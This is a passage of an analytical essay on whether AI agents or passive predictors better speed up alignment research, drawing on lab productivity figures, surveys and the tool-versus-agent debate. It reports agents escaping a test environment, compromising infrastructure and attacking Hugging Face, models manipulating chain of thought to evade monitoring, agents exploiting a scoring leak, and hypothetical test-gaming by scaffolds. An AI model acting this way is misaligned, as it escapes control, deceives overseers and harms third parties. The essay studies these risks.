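Chen and colleagues expect forecasts to become more important as alignment research moves to harder problems. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them reliably. Progress on alignment could then fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. One remedy they propose is training a forecaster to pick the most promising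 experiments before anyone runs them, which would extend Wen and colleagues' work on predicting research outcomes.

The August set-up could also be used to make the missing comparison between predictors and agents. Researchers would work on the same failures with the same benchmarks, some with a predictor and some with agents, and all of them would see their results. Those with a predictor would start out much slower. If a researcher needs one working day to build and test a method, 150 methods would take her about seven months. A predictor that let her skip two thirds of them would cut this to ten weeks, while the agents would finish all 150 in two days. She might not need to test that many, though, if middling methods work nearly as well as the best ones.

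## How much faster do AI companies work with agents, and what holds them back?

An agent can improve a benchmark score over a weekend without making the whole organisation faster, because people still have to choose what to work on, find processors for the runs and judge which results to believe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published figures on how their own staff work with AI. Most count activity, such as hours of agent runtime or lines of code, or report what researchers believe about their own output. Very few measure whether the companies' models are improving faster than before.

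### Counting the agents' work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives the most detail. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total was below the humans'. The figure measures how long agents run, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts at 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human day, including the runtime of helper agents that other agents launch. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as "more than three days of research output" per human day, but six hours on a dead end add as much to the total as six hours on a good idea. An agent may also write in ten minutes what takes a person all day, so the ratio could overstate or understate the agents' contribution.

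Some researchers use agents far more than others. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000.

OpenAI's researchers also run more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, became more widely used, but the company's computing power also grew a great deal, so it is hard to say how much the agents contributed.

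OpenAI researchers seem to be asking colleagues for less help, which may be more convincing evidence. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. Agents seem to have taken over a lot of debugging, which is the work that a question-answering predictor helps with least.

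Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years, because it probably wouldn't have spent that long on them.

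### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI speeds up their work and how much more value they produce with it. METR defines the speed gain as how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. The value gain is how much more a person accomplishes, as they, their team or their managers would judge it. METR asked three questions about value, including how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

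AI raises the value of people's work less than their speed, mainly because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Suppose she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on it, and it would have taken her 120 hours by hand. AI doesn't change her other 36 hours of work. The week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without AI, so AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But without AI she wouldn't have made the website. She would have spent the 4 hours on something else, and if that was about as useful, AI added almost nothing to the value of her week.

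Returns can also diminish, because researchers usually learn less from the twentieth variation on an experiment than from the second, even if an agent runs both equally fast. Research throughput counts sound and usable results, so it is closer to a measure of the work's value than of its speed.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the website effect. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

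Programmers have badly misjudged their own speed before. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, but the error of about 40 percentage points is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, including those in METR's own survey.

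METR ran a follow-up trial in late 2025, but such trials have become harder to run. The developers probably chose different tasks than they would have chosen either with AI freely available or with no AI, so it is unclear how the results apply to ordinary work. The trials may also become more expensive, because people have to do work by hand that an agent would now do quickly.

METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey. METR also examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that this respondent's gain was mostly in quantity.

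But respondents estimated that their value gain rose from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The survey ended in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in total working time.

### Have the models improved any faster?

If researchers really accomplish twice as much, their company's models should eventually improve faster. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. According to the report, AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved.

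According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI produced more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with about that much AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If the 91% and 88% figures refer to the same set of changes, at least 79% of those changes had heavy AI involvement and still needed continued human attention.

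In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His statement and the October finding could both be true, because AI may contribute a lot while overall progress stays at its old rate, if progress from other sources has become harder to get. Some of AI's contribution may also have come after October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but frequent releases don't show that each model improved by as much as before. Kavukcuoglu gave no estimate of the speed-up, so the October finding is the stronger evidence.

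METR (2026) points out that model capabilities are a lagging measure, because a research gain shows up only once a company has built a model with it. To the extent that Google judged by its models' capabilities, a real speed-up in August might not have been visible in October. Anyone using this measure also has to separate the agents' contribution from those of human researchers and additional compute.

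OpenAI thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but doesn't say by how much. It warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its amount of code and number of experiments.

### Choosing and steering

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort the text its agents produced. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text.

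That fraction understates how much agents contribute to planning, because a decision to abandon a project may fit in one sentence while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. As agents get faster, those people have more results to judge in the same amount of time.

Agents also often need help mid-task. In the six months before OpenAI published its figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. An intervention could be a one-line correction or extended help, so the figure doesn't show how much work people spent steering the agents.

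An agent can be held up for days even when it needs only a short intervention. Suppose the researcher with the sycophancy experiment leaves her agent running on Friday evening. At 9 p.m. it finds that two of the tests contradict each other, and it needs her to say which one she cares about. She could answer in two minutes, but she doesn't look until 9 a.m. on Monday, so the agent waits 60 hours. If it guesses instead, it may spend the weekend improving the wrong score.

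Longer tasks give agents more chances to get stuck. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a six-hour task without help, and a week's task consists of seven such pieces with independent chances, the agent will finish the week's task without help less than 1% of the time. Real pieces aren't independent, and agents might recover from some mistakes that people now step in to fix. Still, an agent that is fairly reliable on an afternoon's task may need frequent supervision on a week's task.

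The rate at which Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without corrections, though another copy of Claude makes that judgment. In one of these tasks, Claude took about two hours to find an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. A person would normally need two to three days.

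Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It gave models only the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

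The 64% doesn't mean that the model generally has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone astray. At another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both figures applied to the same model, researchers would have to go astray at about two thirds of all moments for the model to make the better choice half the time.

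A second opinion could be useful long before that. The models in this test only had to suggest a step, which doesn't require an agent that can act. A researcher with a predictor could write down three possible next steps and ask how likely each is to find the cause of her problem. If that saved her from even a few long detours, she would get much of the benefit the test measures, though she would have to think of the steps herself.

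### What people can check

When agents do more work, people have more of it to review. An automated reviewer now helps Anthropic's engineers by reading every proposed change to the code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website, leaving the rest for people or other checks to find.

If nobody uses a result until a person has checked it, then

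usable results = min(*A*, *C*),

where *A* is the number of results that agents finish in a month and *C* is the number that people can check.

Suppose a team of four researchers has a combined 60 working days a month left for dealing with agents after planning and meetings. Their agents finish 60 results a month, and each takes a day and a half to check. The team can check 40, so 20 go unused. The table shows what happens when these conditions change, assuming for now that every checked result is sound.

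| Conditions | Agents finish | People can check | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering needed | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Twice as many agents | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Checking takes half as long | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Half a day of steering per result | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Half a day of steering per result, half as many agents | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When agents need steering, the team gets more usable results by running fewer of them. Sixty results take 30 days of steering, which leaves only 30 days for checking. If the team halves the number of agents, steering takes 15 days and the researchers can check every result.

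Four researchers with a predictor, each needing 5.5 working days per round as in the earlier example, would complete about 15 rounds in the same month. The agents finish four times as many, but the team can use at most 40 of their results, a little under three times what it would get with the predictor. If all 60 results need steering, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 times.

Reviewers can also miss errors that are hard to detect. Suppose 10 of the 40 checked results are wrong. If the reviewers catch 8 of those, they accept 32 results, of which 2 are wrong. If the errors are subtle and the reviewers catch only 2, they accept 38 results, of which 8 are wrong. The team appears more productive in the second case, but it has 30 sound results in both.

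The damage grows when new research builds on old. If a project relies on three of the accepted results, the chance that all three are sound is 82% in the first case but only 49% in the second. Someone may spend months on the project before discovering that a result it relies on is wrong.

Subtle errors are a particular problem in alignment. A training method might teach a model to recognise tests for deception and behave well only on them, and the test results would look like success. A written argument that a system is safe might depend on an assumption that no reviewer thinks to question. More agents can help with checking, but copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors. A separately trained predictor could help more if it made different mistakes, because people could spend their time on the results it rated as unlikely to be correct.

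### Compute and interruptions

OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. Anthropic says that writing and running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Its staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

An organisation in this position has to decide which of its queued experiments to run. Good forecasts become more valuable as the queue grows, because each bad experiment delays a better one. The agents' productivity therefore gives companies a stronger reason to use predictors, although people and agents running the experiments would benefit equally from the forecasts.

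Agents can also halt work. In the summer of 2026, as Kahn describes, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran programs in containers (isolated environments) for training. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

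Other research continued. During those weeks, most of the company's reinforcement learning with Astra, its most capable class of models, tested the new safety and security measures. On 7 August, the company restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and researchers mostly moved to other models instead of stopping. Over the following week, in the training runs OpenAI analysed, the processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that total use fell by only about 2%.

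Even a complete two-week stop would have a modest effect if it happened rarely. If it happened once every six months, it would take up about 8% of the time and reduce a doubled pace of research to about 1.85 times the original pace. If it happened every month, it would cancel nearly the whole gain. Stricter controls also continue to slow experiments after the training resumes.

A passive predictor couldn't break into research infrastructure, so a team that used it as its only helper would avoid incidents caused by the helper. But many alignment researchers study agents, and they would still have to train and run them in secure places.

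Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring. Companies often check an agent by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki says this check is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate that text and can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any. If companies lose this check without a replacement, they will have to supervise their agents more closely or give them less to do.

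### Does alignment research speed up as much?

None of the companies' figures covers alignment researchers separately. OpenAI's include everyone in its research organisation, even people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Much empirical alignment research involves the same daily work as capability research, such as preparing data, fine-tuning models and fixing broken runs, so agents should speed up that work about equally in both fields.

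In an online discussion about handing safety research to AI, one participant guessed that sufficiently cheap and fast agents able to do week-long machine-learning tasks could make safety work 5 to 10 times as fast, even if they had no interesting ideas. Today's agents are getting close to that skill level. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

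By Amdahl's law, agents must take over at least 80% of the work to make a project five times as fast, and at least 90% to make it ten times as fast, even if they do that work instantly. If they take over 90%, they must do it nine times as fast to make the project five times as fast, counting the time people spend giving instructions and checking results. If execution takes up half to three quarters of a training study, as the evidence on time use suggested, instant execution would make the study only two to four times as fast.

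Another participant objected on similar grounds that agents will make mistakes and will need time to explain their experiments, because people can't learn from an experiment without understanding its details. This participant also thought that solving alignment requires a deep understanding of intelligence, which week-long machine-learning tasks mostly won't provide. Someone who agreed with the optimistic estimate replied that ordinary machine-learning research could greatly reduce the danger without that understanding. So they disagree partly about which research is needed, and figures from AI companies can't settle that.

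If cheap agents worked on many safety projects at once, progress would depend more on how many results people can check than on how long each project takes. Checking probably limits alignment research more than capability research, because a bad alignment method can get an excellent score by hiding the problem, while a bad capability method usually gets a disappointing one.

Of the groups surveyed, METR's staff probably do the work closest to alignment research, since they evaluate AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their low estimates could mean that agents help less with this work. METR thinks it more likely that its staff were more realistic, but it also considers that they may do different tasks or have less freedom to switch to the tasks AI does best.

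Chan and colleagues treat the relative speed of safety and capability research as an open question and propose that companies track it. They also want to know whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up as the research accelerates. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will work on alignment too, but says it can't assume safety progress will keep pace.

If alignment researchers gain about as much as METR's respondents, agents currently make their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In the earlier ten-round example, a predictor made a researcher 1.3 times as fast, or 2.2 times if it also removed four rounds. That example used invented numbers and the survey used self-reports, so the similarity is weak evidence that a good predictor could compete with agents as people used them in early 2026. Agents could become more useful relative to predictors as they need less steering, but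 only if people can check their work faster or safely check less of it.

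## Can software ask the questions instead of people?

A researcher using a predictor loses much of her time to typing questions, copying in results and stopping work at night. A program could do the typing and copying, and it could run overnight. Since before either kind of AI could do research, people have argued about whether this would let a question-answering AI keep up with an agent, and whether the combination would still be safe.

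### Tool AI and agent AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised a charity that hoped to work out which goals to give a superintelligent agent. Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the charity had overlooked a safer option, an AI that works as a tool. Both agents and tools calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person along with the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores several routes and lets the driver pick one. Most software calculates and acts in separate steps, so programmers can usually leave out the second step. The resulting tool would have no motive to mislead anyone, and safety researchers could use it to test a proposed goal before giving it to an agent.

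One objection was that a tool may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could list the data it lacked and let people decide whether to collect them. People could gradually drop each kind of human review once it had proved unnecessary. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone in such a hurry would also ignore a theory of safe goals, since using it would slow them down. He may be right, but his answer doesn't show that a tool could work as fast as an agent.

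The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied with one argument about delay and another about learning.

The argument about delay applies Amdahl's law, with the person as the slow step. The better an AI program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person, even if the program is worse in other ways. Something similar happened in chess tournaments where people played with the help of computers. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves. Later they chose among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

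The argument about learning is that an agent can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. It can also decline to act, and then it does as well as a tool. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Choosing well can also greatly reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a model becomes sycophantic once the share of flattering examples in its training data passes some threshold, and a researcher wants to find that threshold to within one percentage point. Testing every percentage takes about 100 experiments, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes seven.

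In a research project, human delay makes each round longer, and poor choices of data make more rounds necessary. Software can remove much of the delay. It can also make some of the choices, since a rule like "test the middle of the range" takes a few lines of ordinary code. But Gwern's case for agents also relies on their learning from their own actions. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. A predictor that learns from a fixed dataset can't practise research this way. Later language models partly support each side, because they got much of their ability from predicting fixed text, but developers then used reinforcement learning to make them good agents. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

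### LawZero's answer

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that people or auditable code can act while the predictor stays passive. They call such code a scaffold, and it can use other tools besides the predictor. People can read the scaffold's goal in its code, whereas a goal that a neural network has picked up in training is hidden among its weights.

The appendix sets conditions on the use of tools such as databases, simulations and programs:

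- A tool call must reduce the error in the predictor's answer to the current question.
- The result may reach the predictor only as context for a question.
- The calls must not train the predictor to steer the world.
- New documents must first go through the step that separates facts from records of what somebody said.
- If a trained component chooses the tool calls, its training may reward better predictions but not effects on the world.

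Elsewhere, the paper adds that whenever the scaffold chooses between outputs, it must follow explicit criteria that people have audited.

It is unclear whether the first condition permits experiments. "Error" here means the gap between the predictor's answer and that of an ideal reasoner with the same data. Even the ideal reasoner would learn something from a new measurement in chemistry, so the measurement does more than reduce error. But an AI experiment is mostly a computation. An ideal reasoner given the code, the data and the random seed could work out the result without running it, so running the experiment reduces the predictor's error. On this reading, the condition suits AI research better than most sciences.

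Bengio and colleagues do not cover how to design an agent with tools. They also warn that their argument does not cover a predictor trained on the consequences of its own actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give a little more detail on how the scaffold and the predictor divide the work. The scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. If it proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Preset thresholds then determine whether the installation goes ahead, needs a person's approval or is replaced by a safer fallback.

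### A debugging loop with no one typing

The researcher's earlier problem, a retrained model whose sycophancy score had got worse, shows what a scaffold could do. By hand, a search of 30 steps took her five hours, at ten minutes a step. With a scaffold, each step might go like this:

1. Some component proposes five possible causes, such as swapped replies in the training examples.
2. The code sends each one to the predictor, along with a log of everything found so far, and gets back five probabilities.
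3. The code picks the test that should separate the likely causes best for the time it takes, and runs it.
4. The code adds the result to the log and starts again, unless one cause has passed 95% or it has done 30 steps.

The log has to follow LawZero's rules for data. The output of a test goes in as a fact. A code comment such as "loads the retrained model" goes in as a record that a programmer wrote those words, and the predictor estimates separately whether they are true. This separation is useful in debugging anyway, because a misleading comment may be why nobody found the bug.

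The researcher no longer has to write queries, copy results or start tests, and the search can run overnight. She also can't leave out the relevant line of the log, as long as the code puts the whole log in every query. But the tests take as long as before, and she still has to decide beforehand which ones the code may run. Afterwards she has to repair the fault and check that the new score is real.

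Proposing the causes is harder to automate. Her search led to a cause that wasn't on her list. People could write a long list in advance, which would be easy to audit, but the loop would get stuck whenever the real cause was missing. Anthropic's agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. The Explainer could propose causes, since its job is to suggest statements that would account for an observation, and so could a language model. The 2026 paper allows a scaffold to call an untrusted agentic model alongside the predictor, and acknowledges that the whole system may then be agentic even though the predictor isn't.

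A person or a program also has to write the repair. In principle, code can use a predictor to produce text by repeatedly getting the probability of each possible next word and picking one. Bengio and colleagues describe this method to show that their predictor could express as much as a language model, not as a way to write software. A program written this way would be a prediction of what some programmer would write, including any mistakes.

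Such a loop would remove part of the agent's lead. In the ten-round project, the researcher with a predictor spent 3 days of each 7.5-day round on building and debugging. If 70% of that time is debugging, as one participant in the 2024 interviews estimated for coding in general, and the loop cuts it from 2.1 days to 0.2, each round takes 5.6 days. If the predictor's forecasts also remove four rounds, she finishes in 34 days instead of 45. The agent left alone took 30 days, or 20 if it also skipped four rounds. The 0.2-day figure is optimistic because debugging includes writing the repairs. To save the remaining building time, the scaffold would need a model that writes code, and it would then contain most of a research agent.

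### What the safety checks cost

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. As LawZero describes it, the predictor first answers the question and then makes two harm estimates: the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, and the probability if it doesn't. The added risk is

Δ = logit(harm if released) − logit(harm if withheld),

where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If Δ reaches a set threshold, the user gets no number.

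In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm without the answer, but if it were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and Δ would be 3.7.

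Each answer therefore takes three estimates instead of one. In the debugging loop, five answers take 15 estimates and comparing the chosen test with doing nothing takes two more, so the step takes 17 estimates rather than five. The added time depends on how long each estimate takes and whether several can run at once. The table is based on an assumed 40 seconds for each of the 30 tests.

| Time per estimate | How the estimates run | Search without checks | Search with checks |
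|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | One at a time | 25 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 2 seconds | In parallel | 21 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 1 minute | One at a time | 2 hours 50 minutes | 8 hours 50 minutes |
| 1 minute | In parallel | 50 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |

The checks add little time when estimates are quick, and the loop is then about as fast as the agent that finished in half an hour. They slow it down a lot if every estimate needs a minute of reasoning with the Explainer. A designer could avoid most of the extra work by checking only the tests, on the grounds that the probabilities go to the code and not to a person. Each step would then take seven estimates, but the unchecked answers would still influence what the code does next.

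False alarms could delay a search more than the estimates do. A search of 30 steps involves 180 checks, one for each answer and each test. If 1% of them wrongly block something harmless, 84% of searches will have at least one false alarm. The code can often carry on without a blocked answer, but if it has to wait for a person, a search that starts on Friday evening may not finish until Monday.

### Does the loop turn the predictor into an agent?

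The loop feeds answers and test results back into the next query, which is almost exactly what Bengio and colleagues warn against in their 2025 plan. They are wary because agents typically keep a lasting record of their goals and situation, which may let hidden goals develop. The predictor keeps no such record, but the loop's log can serve as one. They also consider the possibility that a hidden agent inside the network could work out its situation from clues in the question, and a log of 30 steps contains many more clues than a single question.

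The two papers can be reconciled. The 2025 warning is about the whole system, and the 2026 appendix admits that the whole system may be agentic but argues that the predictor inside it needn't be. Even the 2025 plan suggests that if society does build powerful agents, a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails, would be a good starting point. Safety depends on how much protection an honest predictor gives once fast code is acting on its answers.

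Using software to question a predictor in a loop has some safety advantages over using an autonomous agent. Running the loop doesn't change the predictor's weights, so whatever made it honest in training still holds. An honest probability also doesn't depend on how someone will use it, while an agent with a hidden goal might adjust its answers to prompt the action that serves that goal. People can read the scaffold's goal, limit the number of steps and forbid certain tests. Debugging is also one of the lower-risk uses, because the cause of a failure lies in the past and no prediction can alter it, whereas predicting that next month's plan will succeed may help it succeed.

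But honest answers can still lead to bad actions if the code searches hard enough for a high score. Suppose the scaffold asks how likely each of a thousand changes is to halve the sycophancy score, and one of the changes is to train the model on the test's own questions. An honest predictor might correctly give that change a probability of 0.95. Code that always runs the top option would then cheat on the test, even though no component had a hidden goal. A researcher going through the options by hand would probably notice. The 2025 plan warns that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, because picking the plans most likely to work resembles maximising a reward.

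Defenders of the design can reply that the scaffold should also ask how likely the change is to make the model less sycophantic in conversations unlike the test. An honest predictor would give a low number, whereas an agent pursuing a high score might argue that its method was fine. This seems to me the best reason to expect a scaffolded predictor to be safer than an ordinary agent. But it only works if somebody thought to put the second question in the code, and if the predictor is accurate about the unusual method the search selected. Searching a thousand options tends to find the ones the predictor is most wrong about, and the safety theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes.

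Speed causes a further problem. The 2026 paper points out that many answers may each be acceptable and still combine into a serious harm. If each of the 180 releases in a search raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases add, the total is 1.8, which makes the odds of harm about six times as high. To keep the total for one search below 0.1, the designer would have to limit each release to about 0.0006. If the same total had to cover a hundred searches a month, the limit would be about 0.000006, and it's hard to believe that a neural network's estimates could be that precise. The faster the loop runs, the stricter each check has to be, or the more often someone has to decide whether additional risk is acceptable.

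The guardrail also relies on withholding an answer as the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that takes actions needs a safe default action instead, and stopping halfway through a job isn't always safe.

There will be pressure to loosen these limits. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A predictor could give this answer without having any goals of its own. For example, if the researcher asks whether removing her approval step would speed up the project, the accurate answer is probably yes.

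She could approve the allowed tests once per search instead of approving each step. That would take ten minutes, whereas thirty approvals at ten minutes each would take five hours, as long as debugging by hand. This resembles Karnofsky's idea of dropping review steps as they prove unnecessary, and it seems reasonable for tests that only read files. It is riskier for actions that train models, use large amounts of computing power or reach the internet.

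### What has been argued and what has been tested

Almost all the safety claims in this dispute rest on argument rather than experiment. Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work, but they propose a way to test one of their theorem's assumptions, that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train predictors from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding few wouldn't prove it. Neither result would show what happens when code acts on the predictor's answers.

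There is some evidence that forecasts can speed up research. In experiments that measured scores and hours, forecasts from ordinary language models helped research agents reach good results sooner. An agent wrote the programs in those experiments, which didn't use LawZero's predictor, guardrail or conditions on tools.

Researchers could test part of the safety question now, using an ordinary language model in place of the predictor. They could give the loop a scoring service with a known leak, like the ones Anthropic's agents exploited in the April study. They would then count how often the loop exploits the leak under three conditions: a person approves every step, a person approves only the list of allowed tests, or nobody approves anything. The experiment would measure how much cheating comes from the search alone, but it couldn't show whether LawZero's training prevents hidden goals.

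## Would the slower route be fast enough?

A slower helper is good enough if it gets the necessary research done before AI systems become dangerous. In a simple model, that happens when

researchers × years available × speed-up ≥ work needed,

where one unit of work is what a researcher does in a year without AI help.

Suppose the work comes to 10,000 researcher-years and 500 people are doing it. Without help, they need 20 years. In the ten-round example, the predictor made a researcher up to 2.2 times as fast, and the agent made a researcher up to 5 times as fast. At those speeds, they would finish in 9.1 years with the predictor or 4 years with the agent. If they had only three years, they would need to work 6.7 times as fast, which is more than either the predictor or the agent provides.

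In three years, the researchers would complete 3,300 researcher-years of work with the predictor and 7,500 with agents. LawZero's predictor, unlike agents, isn't available yet. If it arrived a year into that period, the 3,300 would fall to 2,700.

### How much work is there?

All these numbers are assumptions, and the amount of work is the most uncertain. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Carlsmith allows for the possibility that no amount of research at the level of the best human experts would be enough.

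The answer also depends on how much of the research people must do themselves. They may only need to get as far as an alignment MVP, which could do much of the rest. For this reason, Carlsmith no longer thinks the right question is how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. If building the MVP took 1,000 researcher-years, the 500 researchers would finish in eleven months with the predictor and five months with agents, so the slower route would be fast enough unless time was extremely short.

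This uncertainty makes the agents' extra speed matter less. Suppose the work could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, with every tenfold range equally likely. The chance that three years is long enough is then 51% with the predictor and 63% with agents. The extra speed changes the outcome in only 12% of cases, because in the rest either both helpers would finish in time or neither would. Those 12 percentage points would still matter a great deal if failing to finish in time would lead to a catastrophe.

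The model also overstates how much adding people would help. It implies that 5,000 researchers would finish in two years without any AI. But if the work includes six discoveries that have to come one after another, and each takes 18 months, it will take at least nine years however many people work on it. If the predictor and the agent speed up these discoveries as much as the rest of the work, the predictor would cut the nine years to 4.1 and the agent would cut them to 1.8. Some steps may be impossible to speed up, because researchers can't test a method on a more capable AI model until that model has been built.

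### How much time is left?

Forecasts of the time available became much shorter during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) discussed when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

By November, the same group was forecasting a more demanding milestone for 2027, a "superhuman AI researcher" (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think a company will probably get there that year unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less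 than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

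Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, also thinks a year might be enough to build superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist by then.

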